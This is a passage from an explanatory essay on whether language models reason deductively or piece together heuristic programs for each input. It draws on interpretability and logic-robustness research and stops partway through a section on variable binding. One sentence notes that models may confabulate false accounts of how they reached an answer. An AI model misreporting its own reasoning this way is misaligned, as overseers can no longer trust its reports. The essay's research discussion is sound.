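# Do language models reason deductively, or assemble a program of heuristics for each input?

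## What programs, heuristics, search and deduction mean for a language model

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. It can answer questions, write software and prove theorems, all of which people do by reasoning. Researchers disagree about what kind of computation produces the answers. One view is that a model handles each input with a small program, which it retrieves or assembles from learned rules of thumb. The rival view is that models learn general procedures that work for every input of a given kind, and can use them to reason deductively.

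The difference affects how much we can trust a model's answers to new questions. Rules of thumb can get thousands of test questions right and then fail on the next one for a reason nobody foresaw, whereas a general procedure that works on small cases should also work on larger ones.

### How a model produces an answer

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block of artificial neurons then works on each position separately. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. One run from input text to prediction is called a forward pass. The number of layers is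 fixed, which limits how many steps can build on one another within a pass.

A language model makes one pass for each token it writes. The software adds that token to the text, and the next pass starts from the longer text. Later passes can also use the model's internal activity at earlier positions. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes this way before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior tended to earn a reward, which may be given for a correct final answer.

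### Programs, heuristics and search

A network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers, but the computation varies with the input. The network uses different parts for a question about French verbs than for a long division. An input-dependent program is the computation that the fixed weights carry out on one input. The existence of such programs is hardly in dispute, since even a pocket calculator does different things for addition and multiplication. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and likens a model to a database of programs. Researchers disagree about what the programs consist of.

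A language model might produce its answers with a bag of heuristics or with a general procedure. A heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer on many inputs but is not guaranteed to do so on all of them. A bag of heuristics is a large set of these rules whose combined outputs produce an answer, with no single method behind them. A general procedure is one method that works for every input of a given kind, as column addition works for any two whole numbers.

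Word overlap is a well-known heuristic in language research. A model deciding whether one sentence follows from another can get many pairs right by answering "yes" whenever the two share most of their words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested for this with pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so overlap alone could not show whether the second followed. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured reliance on overlap as accuracy on pairs where it points to the right answer minus accuracy on pairs where it misleads. A model that ignores overlap should score near zero, and the paper found that larger models relied on it less.

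Search means generating several candidates, testing them, and keeping or dropping each according to the result. For example, a chess program searches when it tries out moves and discards the losing ones. A player who recognises the position and plays the usual reply does so without searching.

### Deduction, with a worked example

Deductive reasoning follows rules that produce only valid arguments, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a contrasting example, in which someone infers that another swan is white because every swan seen so far was white. The evidence makes that conclusion likely, but the swan may be black.

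A proof procedure is a mechanical way of deriving conclusions from premises. It is sound if everything it derives follows from the premises, and complete if it derives everything that follows. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a procedure that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every statement is complete.

Take four rules and two facts about an imaginary island.

1. If the river is high, the ferry stays in port.
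2. If the ferry stays in port and Mill Bridge is icy, the island is out of reach.
3. If the island is out of reach, Mill School is empty.
4. If the wind is strong, Hill Market is empty.

The facts are that the river is high and that Mill Bridge is icy. Does it follow that Mill School is empty?

Forward chaining answers the question by applying every rule whose conditions all hold, adding the results to the facts, and repeating until nothing new follows. In the first round, only rule 1 applies, and it adds that the ferry stays in port. Both conditions of rule 2 now hold, so the second round adds that the island is out of reach. In the third round, rule 3 adds that Mill School is empty. A fourth round adds nothing, because no fact or rule establishes a strong wind. The answer is therefore yes for Mill School but no for Hill Market, which may be empty for some other reason, though this does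 not follow from the facts and rules. For rules of this form (a list of conditions, one conclusion, no "or" and no "not"), forward chaining is both sound and complete for single statements like these. It also needs no search, since it never has to pick one rule over another. Search is needed when there are too many rules to apply them all and the reasoner has to try some lines of reasoning and abandon others.

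A word-overlap heuristic for the same problem answers "yes" if the statement in question shares a content word with one of the two facts, and "no" otherwise. "Mill School is empty" shares "Mill" with "Mill Bridge is icy", so the heuristic gives "yes". "Hill Market is empty" shares no content word with either fact, so it gives "no". Both answers are right, even though the heuristic doesn't use any of the rules.

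Suppose we rename Mill School to Hill School and Hill Market to Mill Market throughout. Forward chaining runs exactly as before and finds that Hill School is empty and that nothing follows about Mill Market. The heuristic now misses the conclusion about Hill School, so it is not complete, and accepts a conclusion about Mill Market that does not follow, so it is not sound.

### Three things that should make no difference

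The renaming works as a test because validity, on the usual account, depends on an argument's form and not its subject matter. If we replace a name throughout an argument with one that isn't already in it, a deductive procedure must give the same answer.

The order of the premises should not matter either. If Rule 4 came first and the facts last, the same conclusions would follow.

An irrelevant premise should not change the answer either. If the original problem also says that Hill Market has a clock, forward chaining gives the same answers as before, but the overlap heuristic now wrongly gives yes for Hill Market. A conclusion that already follows will survive any added premise, a property logicians call monotonicity, but one that does not follow may come to follow if the added premise is relevant. For example, adding "the wind is strong" would change the answer for the market. As the Stanford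 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some logics lack some of these properties. Relevant logics do not allow premises to be added freely, and certain others keep track of premise order. All three properties hold for the everyday if-then problems that researchers set language models.

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind for language models. They rewrote logic problems into variants with the same correct answer and checked whether the verdict changed. One model correctly accepted a conclusion about a text-summarising system, then switched to "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful terms. Across six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (since replaced by newer versions), renaming terms changed the verdict in about 33% of pairs. Changing the premises, such as by reordering them or adding an irrelevant one, changed it in about 16%.

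*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) points out that deduction requires every step to be correct. But a system can follow a sound procedure and still make mistakes, so a changed verdict does not rule out deduction. If each step is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, a fifty-step derivation will be free of errors only about 60% of the time. Such a system would make more mistakes on longer problems, roughly regardless of wording, whereas a heuristic makes mistakes wherever its cue misleads, even on short problems. The pattern of errors is therefore more informative than their number. Passing the tests does not prove deduction either. The overlap heuristic above gives the same verdict however the premises are ordered, and a machine that always answers "yes" passes all three tests.

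### Where the reasoning happens

"The model reasons" can be a claim about a single forward pass, the text a model writes over many passes, or a model working with tools. Evidence for one claim can be nearly irrelevant to another.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, an early transformer, on problems much like the island one. The paper shows that BERT's weights can be set by hand so that, in a single pass, each layer performs one round of forward chaining. With *n* layers, the network then solves every problem that needs up to *n* − 2 steps. When BERT was instead trained on examples, it got 95.5% of six-step problems right if they were generated in the same way as its training data. On six-step problems of the same kind generated by another method, it got 57.3% right, not much better than a coin toss. It had learned statistical cues.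 One cue available to it was the number of rules. Correct deduction is monotonic, meaning that extra rules can only add provable statements, so problems with many rules more often have the answer "yes".

That result shows that a network able to represent a procedure may still fail to learn it, but it doesn't rule out that another network will. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) changed both the design and the training of small transformers. They trained them partly on pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which weakens such cues. With enough layers, the models' direct answers were nearly as accurate as those they gave after writing out the steps, but the models still needed to write out the steps for proofs longer than any in training.

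A large commercial model can mix both kinds of computation in one pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a circuit (a set of parts inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation) that leads from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, along with a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. They tested the two-step route with an intervention, which means changing part of the network's internal activity to see the effect. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model's answer became Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used a real intermediate step in this example, but the researchers picked the example because their method worked on it.

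Written reasoning works differently, because each finished step becomes input for the next pass. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, call this horizontal reasoning and contrast it with vertical reasoning through the layers. In their test problems, the network receives rules such as A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E in scrambled order and must decide whether A → E follows. A two-layer network learned to write out the chain link by link and then give the verdict. They caution that this result from a small network does not show that large models use the same mechanism.

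Models also use heuristics when they write out their steps. In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) gave models problems such as one in which Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The models had to work out how many apples Judy has. Her mother's apples are irrelevant, but models often calculated them anyway, apparently because the name "Judy" appears in both that premise and the question. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 used an irrelevant premise 21% of the time when it shared no name with the question and 36% when it did. In a separate test with artificial problems, such distractors influenced models most in the early steps and less as they got closer to the answer. Those models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the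 results still show that a chain of thought can contain sound steps that a model chose using a heuristic.

With tools, the guarantee can come from outside the model. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several separate proof checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a second, independently written kernel checked nearly 1.5 million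 declarations without finding an error.

The proof is valid however Claude found it, and a kernel would accept the same steps from any source. But the kernel only checks steps; it does not propose lemmas, and nobody finds 17 million lines of correct proof by luck. The case therefore shows that a system containing a language model can produce very long deductions, but leaves open what happens in any one forward pass.

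People on the two sides often have different levels in mind. The post *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, on the forum LessWrong, has a title that fits the single pass fairly well. Readers replied that models write many tokens in sequence, so they can reason over a whole text even if each pass is shallow, and that crude mechanisms can add up to something quite unlike themselves. One can accept the post's picture and the replies together. A real conflict needs both sides to be talking about the same level, and there are four points on which they do part:

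- whether models do arithmetic by one method or by many rules of thumb;
- whether they search through possibilities before they answer;
- whether written reasoning carries out a general procedure or assembles a new program for each problem;
- whether their conclusions hold up as logic requires, staying valid and consistent when only the wording changes.

When asked how it reached an answer, a model may confabulate, which means giving a sincere-sounding but false account of the method it used. Some take this as evidence that models lack metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, for example knowing whether one knows something.

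## The view that a model selects and combines small programs for each input

François Chollet set out this view in 2023 in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*. He starts with word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013 to represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers). Words that often appear together have similar vectors. The researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" led to a point close to "queen". Adding a single fixed vector therefore acted as a small function that turned male nouns into their female equivalents. Adding another turned singular words into plurals, although nobody had trained the system to do either.

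According to Chollet, a language model contains millions of such functions, which he calls "vector programs". They can be far more complicated than adding a vector because the model has dozens of layers, while word2vec had one. He compares the model to a database that stores programs as well as facts, and a prompt to a search query.

His example is a prompt that asks the model to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare. The words "rewrite this in the style of" are the program key, which points to a location in the space of programs. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the program's inputs, and the model's reply is the output. Asking for Emily Dickinson instead would run the same program on a different input.

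An ordinary database returns a stored entry or nothing. Chollet's database of programs is continuous, so a slightly different key ("Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of") leads to a slightly different program. It is also interpolative, so the points between stored programs are programs too. Users can therefore retrieve programs that were not stored during training, though some of them will be wrong or meaningless.

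Chollet concludes that the first wording a user thinks of is unlikely to point to the best program, so he advises trying several and keeping the one that works best. He argues that this would be unnecessary if models understood requests, because "rewrite" and "rephrase" carry the same information about the task. But the two words are not exact synonyms, and a human editor might also treat them differently. His argument is stronger for changes that leave the task exactly as it was, such as renaming terms, which changed models' verdicts in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

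Chollet calls the database "only a mental model" and recommends keeping several in mind. He wrote this before reasoning models existed, and later described one of them, OpenAI's o3, differently.

### Small functions and shallow circuits

The heuristics hypothesis, posted on LessWrong in 2024, concerns what the programs consist of. Its author proposes that a network's computation is a large collection of simple functions learned from the training data. One might add to the evidence for "dog" when the network has detected both a dog's ears and a dog's snout. Another might return Paris when given the Eiffel Tower. Each layer contains many of these functions, and later layers use their outputs. The network handles new inputs by combining the functions in ways that never occurred in training. The author suggests that one forward pass might use between a thousand and a million of them, but says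 this figure is made up.

The post uses "heuristic" for any small, understandable function, including exact ones such as logical AND as well as rules of thumb that sometimes fail. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with planning and search, which the author expects to be built from the same small parts. The author's evidence includes models that do arithmetic with many neurons that each act as a rule of thumb. The author also warns of a streetlight effect, since researchers would find simple functions first, because they are the easiest to find, even if the network did much else.

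The LessWrong post on lookup tables of shallow circuits, from March 2026, adds an account of how the parts fit together. It proposes that a model is a huge table of circuits, each only a limited number of steps deep. The circuits are composable, meaning that one can take another's output as its input. They also share neurons, an arrangement called superposition, so a network can hold many more circuits than if each had its own neurons. The post's author would have expected systems as capable as today's to pursue goals ruthlessly, and offers this account to explain why they mostly don't.

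The author argues that whatever chooses among the circuits must also be very shallow, using only features of the problem that the network can detect quickly and in parallel. This fits the author's informal impression that models tackle hard problems by trying one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to work out a new one. If the selector is this shallow, a problem with misleading surface features should trigger the wrong circuit, even if the model has the right one.

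*Circuits in Superposition 2* addresses whether such a table could exist in theory, by calculating how many small circuits a larger network can run without too much interference between them. The number grows in proportion to the network's parameters (its weights), and the circuits together must have fewer parameters than the network. A network with a trillion parameters could therefore hold at most a billion separate circuits of a thousand parameters each. Even a table that large would be much too small to have an entry for every problem someone might pose, so the model would have to handle most problems by combining circuits. A reader's comment on *Rotations in Superposition* says the bottleneck is reliably determining which circuits should be active, and adds that language models do seem to compute on/off signals for circuits separately from the circuits themselves.

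In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the prediction error of real language models falls in inverse proportion to their number of layers. They think this is probably because many layers perform similar functions and their errors average out, rather than each layer building on the last. We would expect this if most of the computation were shallow. But prediction error is averaged over all kinds of text, most of which needs little reasoning, so it would hardly change if a model also had a few deep procedures that mattered only for hard problems.

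### How fixed weights carry out different computations

Two mechanisms, one in each part of a transformer's layers, let the same weights carry out different computations.

In attention, the network computes a score for each pair of token positions, *s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢᵀ*Mx*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the vectors at positions *i* and *j* and *M* is a fixed matrix. It then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

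*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Position *i* receives the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ*Vx*ⱼ over all the positions *j* it can draw on, where *V* is another fixed matrix. If there are two such positions, with scores of 2 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the information comes from the first position. Another input might give scores of 0 and 2, and most of the information would come from the second. *M* and *V* are the same for both inputs, but the information takes a different route.

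The block of neurons in each layer works more like a set of switches. In its simplest form it uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Leaving out some constants, the block computes *W*₂ReLU(*W*₁*x*), where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are fixed matrices. The same thing can be written as

*W*₂*D*(*x*)*W*₁*x*

where *D*(*x*) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron whose input is positive and a 0 for every other neuron. Once *D*(*x*) is settled, what remains is a plain linear map. The input *x* thus does two jobs, since it switches neurons on or off and then passes through whichever map results. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 on/off patterns, and large models have many thousands of neurons in each layer. (Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, which turn neurons up and down instead of fully on and off.)

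Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Neuron A receives *x*, neuron B receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs.

| | *x* = 3 | *x* = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to neuron A | 3 | −3 |
| Input to neuron B | −3 | 3 |
| Neuron switched on | A | B |
| Resulting linear map | multiply by 1 | multiply by −1 |
| Output | 3 | 3 |

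One could describe this network as a database of two programs, "leave the number alone" and "flip its sign", with a selector that chooses between them based on the number's sign. That description is accurate, but the network also computes one general function that is correct for every number. The fact that a network runs different programs for different inputs therefore doesn't favor either view.

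Suppose the network is changed to compute ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x* − 100*c*), where *c* is 1 if the number is in bold type and 0 if it isn't. For −3 in ordinary type, the output is still 3. For −3 in bold, neuron B receives 3 − 100 = −97 and stays off, so the output is 0. The network has selected the wrong program because of an irrelevant feature. This fault never affects positive numbers, so a test containing only positive numbers would miss it.

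We therefore need to find out whether irrelevant features affect which program a language model selects. For example, a number's sign is relevant to its absolute value, but its typeface is not. We also need to know which inputs the programs cover. A table that lists the absolute value of every whole number from −10 to 10 works for any typeface, but it has no entry for −11.

### Examples in the prompt as a program key

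If prompts select programs, researchers should be able to find that selection inside a model. Most work on this studies in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will usually continue with "small".

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, treat this selection as re-weighting algorithms that the network already contains. They asked GPT-3.5 models for random coin flips and included in the prompt some flips that followed a repeating pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models produced random-looking sequences when the prompt contained only a few flips, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern when it contained more.

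In the researchers' probabilistic account of the switch, a model might average the predictions of several hypotheses about the source of the flips, weighting each by how well it fits, or it might select the best-fitting hypothesis and ignore the others. They took the abrupt change as a sign of selection, but averaging can also look abrupt. Suppose that a fair coin starts out a thousand times more probable than the pattern. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds, because a fair coin would match it only half the time. The pattern's probability is then about 11% after seven flips, 51% after ten and 89% after thirteen. The experiment is good evidence that the prompt changes which algorithm dominates, but weaker evidence that the model picks only one.

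In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the signal that selects which program to run. They focused on attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. They recorded each head's average output on prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. Then they gave the model prompts with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten that helped most across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task.

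Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples made the model perform the task. Across six simple tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models got right when they had ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the sentence "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", it gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

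The vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computation that produces the answer rather than carrying the answer itself. They call the vector a "rudimentary form of function references", because one part of a computer program can similarly call another by name. Adding two function vectors together also produced, to some extent, a vector for the combined task. These experiments are the best evidence for Chollet's separation of program key from program input, because the researchers could move the key to a new prompt and the model would run the program there.

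The prompts Chollet described as keys were instructions rather than examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction method to other kinds of prompt to compare instructions with examples.

Task vectors are a related idea. Researchers copy a layer's whole activity at a single token, usually the last one before the answer, instead of picking out a few heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that a model first computes a representation of the task and then applies it to the question. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

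Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied when task vectors form. In Google's Gemma 3 models, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's task from almost any formatting token, but a vector that could make the model do the task in another prompt generally appeared only at the token just before the answer. When a prompt called for several different tasks in sequence, the vector at that point covered only the first. The models seem to have set up each later task when they reached it.

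Vectors taken after more examples worked better on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were counting the colors and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at counting as they saw more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. The researchers suggest that counting may require a model to keep track of a running state, which a vector from one token does not capture. Their method changes one layer at one token, so it could easily miss a procedure spread over several layers or tokens.

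The method works best on antonyms and capital cities, perhaps because these tasks are close to lookups. A model with general procedures would also need a way to start them, so finding what starts a procedure doesn't show how the procedure works, just as finding a calculator's addition key doesn't show how the calculator adds.

### Programs made of whole layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, take the word "program" more literally. They treat each layer of a trained model as a function that a program can call. An execution program is a list of layers in the order they run. In a five-layer model, the ordinary forward pass is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The program 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 runs layer 1 twice and skips layer 2. A program is valid for a question if it leads to the right answer.

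The researchers looked for valid programs with Monte Carlo tree search. The search started from the ordinary order of layers and made changes, each of which skipped or repeated a block of up to four layers. It then ran the altered model on the question and assigned a reward of 1 if the result matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. It spent more time on variations of programs that had done well, and it penalized longer programs. They tested four fairly small models on mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, and the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

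The search found a shorter program that gave the right answer for 71.9% of the problems a model already got right and 34.0% of those it got wrong. The share of problems with at least one valid program was far above the models' normal accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, that share was 92.4% at the easiest level, where normal accuracy was 42.3%, and 44.2% at the hardest, where normal accuracy was 8.6%.

No one could get these accuracies in practice, because the search used the correct answers. Trying many altered versions of a model and keeping any that answers correctly also counts answers that are right by chance. More importantly, the researchers' software did the searching. Without that software, each of these models runs all its layers in the same order on every question.

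The researchers also trained a small separate network to choose a program in advance from the question, without access to the correct answer. The gains were much smaller with this network. On held-out problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single try rose from 57.4% to 61.0% at the easiest level and from 11.7% to 16.0% at the hardest. The network was also not always the best method. On physics questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 39.0% with it and 47.7% with another method that only skips layers. On arithmetic word problems, however, the layer-skipping method scored only 9.0%, compared with 81.4% for the network.

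The study shows that layers are surprisingly reusable, and that a model's fixed layer order is often not the best one for a given question. This fits Liu and colleagues' picture of many similar, loosely connected layers. The study is not evidence that models assemble programs themselves, because the assembly happened outside the model.

### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

Any computation that a digital computer can perform breaks down into logic gates, which are small, simple functions. In the heuristics hypothesis's broad sense of the word, then, column addition, a chess program and a proof checker are all bags of heuristics. The hypothesis's author concedes that, with a big enough bag, it fits whatever a network does.

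The author's defense is that the hypothesis also predicts something that could be false, which is that people will be able to understand the parts and how they work together. One LessWrong reader replied that this does not follow. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a diagram of all of them would explain almost nothing about what the computer is doing. The reader suggested that some combination of restrictions like these would turn the intuition into a real hypothesis:

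- each heuristic depends on fewer than five heuristics below it and influences fewer than five above it;
- no more than 30 bits of information go into or come out of a heuristic;
- a person can understand a heuristic by referring to at most four others in the same layer;
- the model uses each heuristic in fewer than five different ways across all its data;
- the whole model has fewer than 50 layers of heuristics;
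- large groups of heuristics working in parallel often output the same type of information.

The author agreed that limits of this kind would make the hypothesis stronger, but wanted more experiments before committing to any.

The restrictions would make the hypothesis testable, but they would not settle the dispute with the rival view, because a textbook example of a general procedure could also meet them. For example, a circuit could add two twenty-digit numbers by the school method. Each part would take two digits and a carry, and pass on one digit and another carry. It would have few connections, handle only a few bits and always do the same job, and twenty such steps are well within the limit of 50 layers. The hypothesis is an alternative to the rival view only if "heuristic" is used in the narrower sense, where the parts go wrong on some inputs and no general method underlies them.

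*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* presents statistical tests for whether a proposed circuit explains a model's behavior. They test whether the circuit preserves the behavior, whether the behavior is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The paper applies the tests to six circuits from earlier research.

A rule can also match a model's output without explaining it. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* compares models' predictions with simple rules that predict the next token from a few of the preceding ones. On simple children's stories, the best set of rules matched the model's top prediction up to 79% of the time. The paper calls this a description because it finds a rule that agrees with the model in each case only after the fact, whereas an explanation would predict beforehand which rule would apply. Supporters of the claim about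 a shallow selector would likewise have to name the surface features that trigger a circuit, then show that changing those features switches the circuit.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a test that doesn't require access to a model's internals. According to the theory, a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It distinguishes a task's difficulty from its rarity, and predicts that rarity matters more for models than for people. For example, switching from chess to "chmess", which is chess with slightly altered rules, should reduce a model's performance more than that of a human player of similar strength. The drop should be much smaller for a model that could reason from whatever rules it was given.

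The phrase "sufficiently similar" is too vague to test on its own, and the comparison with people makes the theory more specific. Before the Lean-checked proof of November 2026, there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to learn from, but a supporter of the theory could reply that each step of the new proof resembled something in the training data. Unless someone chooses a measure of similarity before seeing the results, supporters can explain every success by saying the problem was similar enough to the training data, and every failure by saying it was too rare there.

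## The view that models learn general procedures and reason with them

People who hold the rival view can accept that models use rules of thumb. They claim that training also produces general procedures, and that a model can pass the result of one step to the next, whatever that result is. Deduction needs both the procedures and the ability to pass results along. In the island problem, forward chaining worked because each rule could use facts that other rules had just added.

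### The argument from training

Training should favor general methods over lists of special cases, because a network has a fixed number of weights. As the training examples become more varied, a growing list of special cases will at some point no longer fit in those weights, while a general method still will. For example, a table of sums for every pair of three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, and one for four-digit numbers needs 81 million. The school method of addition needs only 200 facts, two for each pair of digits (one with a carry and one without), and the same 200 are enough for numbers of any length.

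*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about language. A model reading "cats chase dogs" has to represent cats as the subject and dogs as the object. It could store a separate vector for every combination of a word and a position, but with 50,000 words and 20 positions that would take a million vectors. Storing words and positions separately, with one way of combining them, would take 50,020 vectors.

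The argument's weak point is that training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which reduces the error a little, and this process need not lead to the most compact complete solution. A rule of thumb that works on most examples reduces the error quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, BERT learned statistical cues even though its weights could have represented forward chaining. A very large model also has room for a very large lookup table. The argument is therefore a reason to expect general procedures mainly where the training data contain many cases in which shortcuts fail.

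### A transformer built to follow symbolic rules

In the 1980s, critics argued that neural networks were unsuited to manipulating symbols. In response, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues worked out a transformer's weights by hand instead of training it (*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, 2024). Their network runs a production system, which is a list of rules that each change the stored symbols when those symbols meet the rule's condition.

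The task is to rearrange meaningless symbols by following an example. Suppose the prompt shows that B C V D E becomes D E V B C, and then gives F G V J K L. The correct continuation is J K L V F G.

Each token position in the network stores several variables, such as its own symbol, the symbol before it, and the part of the prompt it belongs to. Each layer carries out one rule, and attention does the work. Suppose the network has just written J. The rule for continuing a run of symbols looks for a position in the new question whose preceding symbol is J. The current position supplies a query containing those two requirements, and every position supplies a key containing its own values. If each possible value has its own neuron, the dot product of query and key counts the requirements that a position meets:

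score = (query · key) / (number of requirements)

The position holding K meets both conditions, so it scores 2/2 = 1. The position holding G is in the new question but comes after F, so it scores 1/2. Attention goes only to a position that scores exactly 1 and copies its symbol, which here is K. This description leaves out a third variable, which stops the rule from continuing past the end of a part. The rule doesn't contain J or K, so it works for any symbols.

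The full program has 29 rules. The researchers tested it on 1,000 examples of each of four kinds. They also trained three transformers from scratch on the same task. The training examples had one, two or four parts, and each part was one, two or four symbols long.

| Test | Hand-built network | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100% | 86% to nearly 100% |
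| New symbols | 100% | under 1% |
| Parts seven symbols long | 100% | 63–71% |
| Seven parts | 100% | 18–33% |

The result for new symbols is a somewhat unfair measure of the trained networks, because they had seen those symbols only in trivial prompts that copied a single symbol. A large language model has seen nearly all its tokens many times. GPT-4, the best language model the researchers tried in 2024, solved 75 of 100 problems.

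Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their rule language can express any computation a computer can perform. The proof uses layers that repeat until some condition holds, and positions that can read later positions. An ordinary language model has neither within a forward pass, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

The construction refutes the claim that attention could never apply rules to arbitrary symbols. It leaves open whether any trained model does so, and the researchers write that their work addresses "computability, and not learnability". It also gives people who study trained models specific features to look for: variables stored in separate parts of the model's activity, and attention that tests conditions on them.

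### Symbols inside trained models

McCoy and colleagues looked for the variables. If a model represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same to it, because addition ignores order. The researchers proposed that models bind each element, or filler, to a role such as subject or object:

*E* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *E* is the representation, *f*ᵢ is the vector for a filler and *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and *W* and *b* are the same for all inputs. In the simplest version, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, so the pair CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3].

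They fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced those representations with the formula's output, the models behaved almost as before. They also used the formula to edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" to the object, and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". When they fitted the formula only to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked for sentences in which it was, which a separate entry for each word in each position would not explain.

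This is strong evidence about how models store information, but weaker evidence about how they use it, since heuristics can use well-organized information as easily as a general procedure can.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 70B performs operations in three stages when it continues sequences that follow an abstract rule. Given a list of triples in which the third word always repeats the first, early attention heads would replace the words with variables, X and Y, according to which words match. Heads in the middle layers would work out that X comes next, and later heads would fetch the word that X stands for. The middle stage works only with variables, much as a production rule does.

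### Tracing variables through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tracked how a procedure formed during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that set a variable equal to a digit or another variable, and a final line that asks for one variable's value. If a program contains the lines c = 5, b = 8, q = b and z = q, in that order, and then asks for z, the model has to go from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. Chains have up to four links, and every program contains irrelevant assignments, some of which branch off the correct chain.

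A model would solve few problems by memorizing chains, because 26 letters, ten digits and 16 lines allow about 87 million chains of three links alone.

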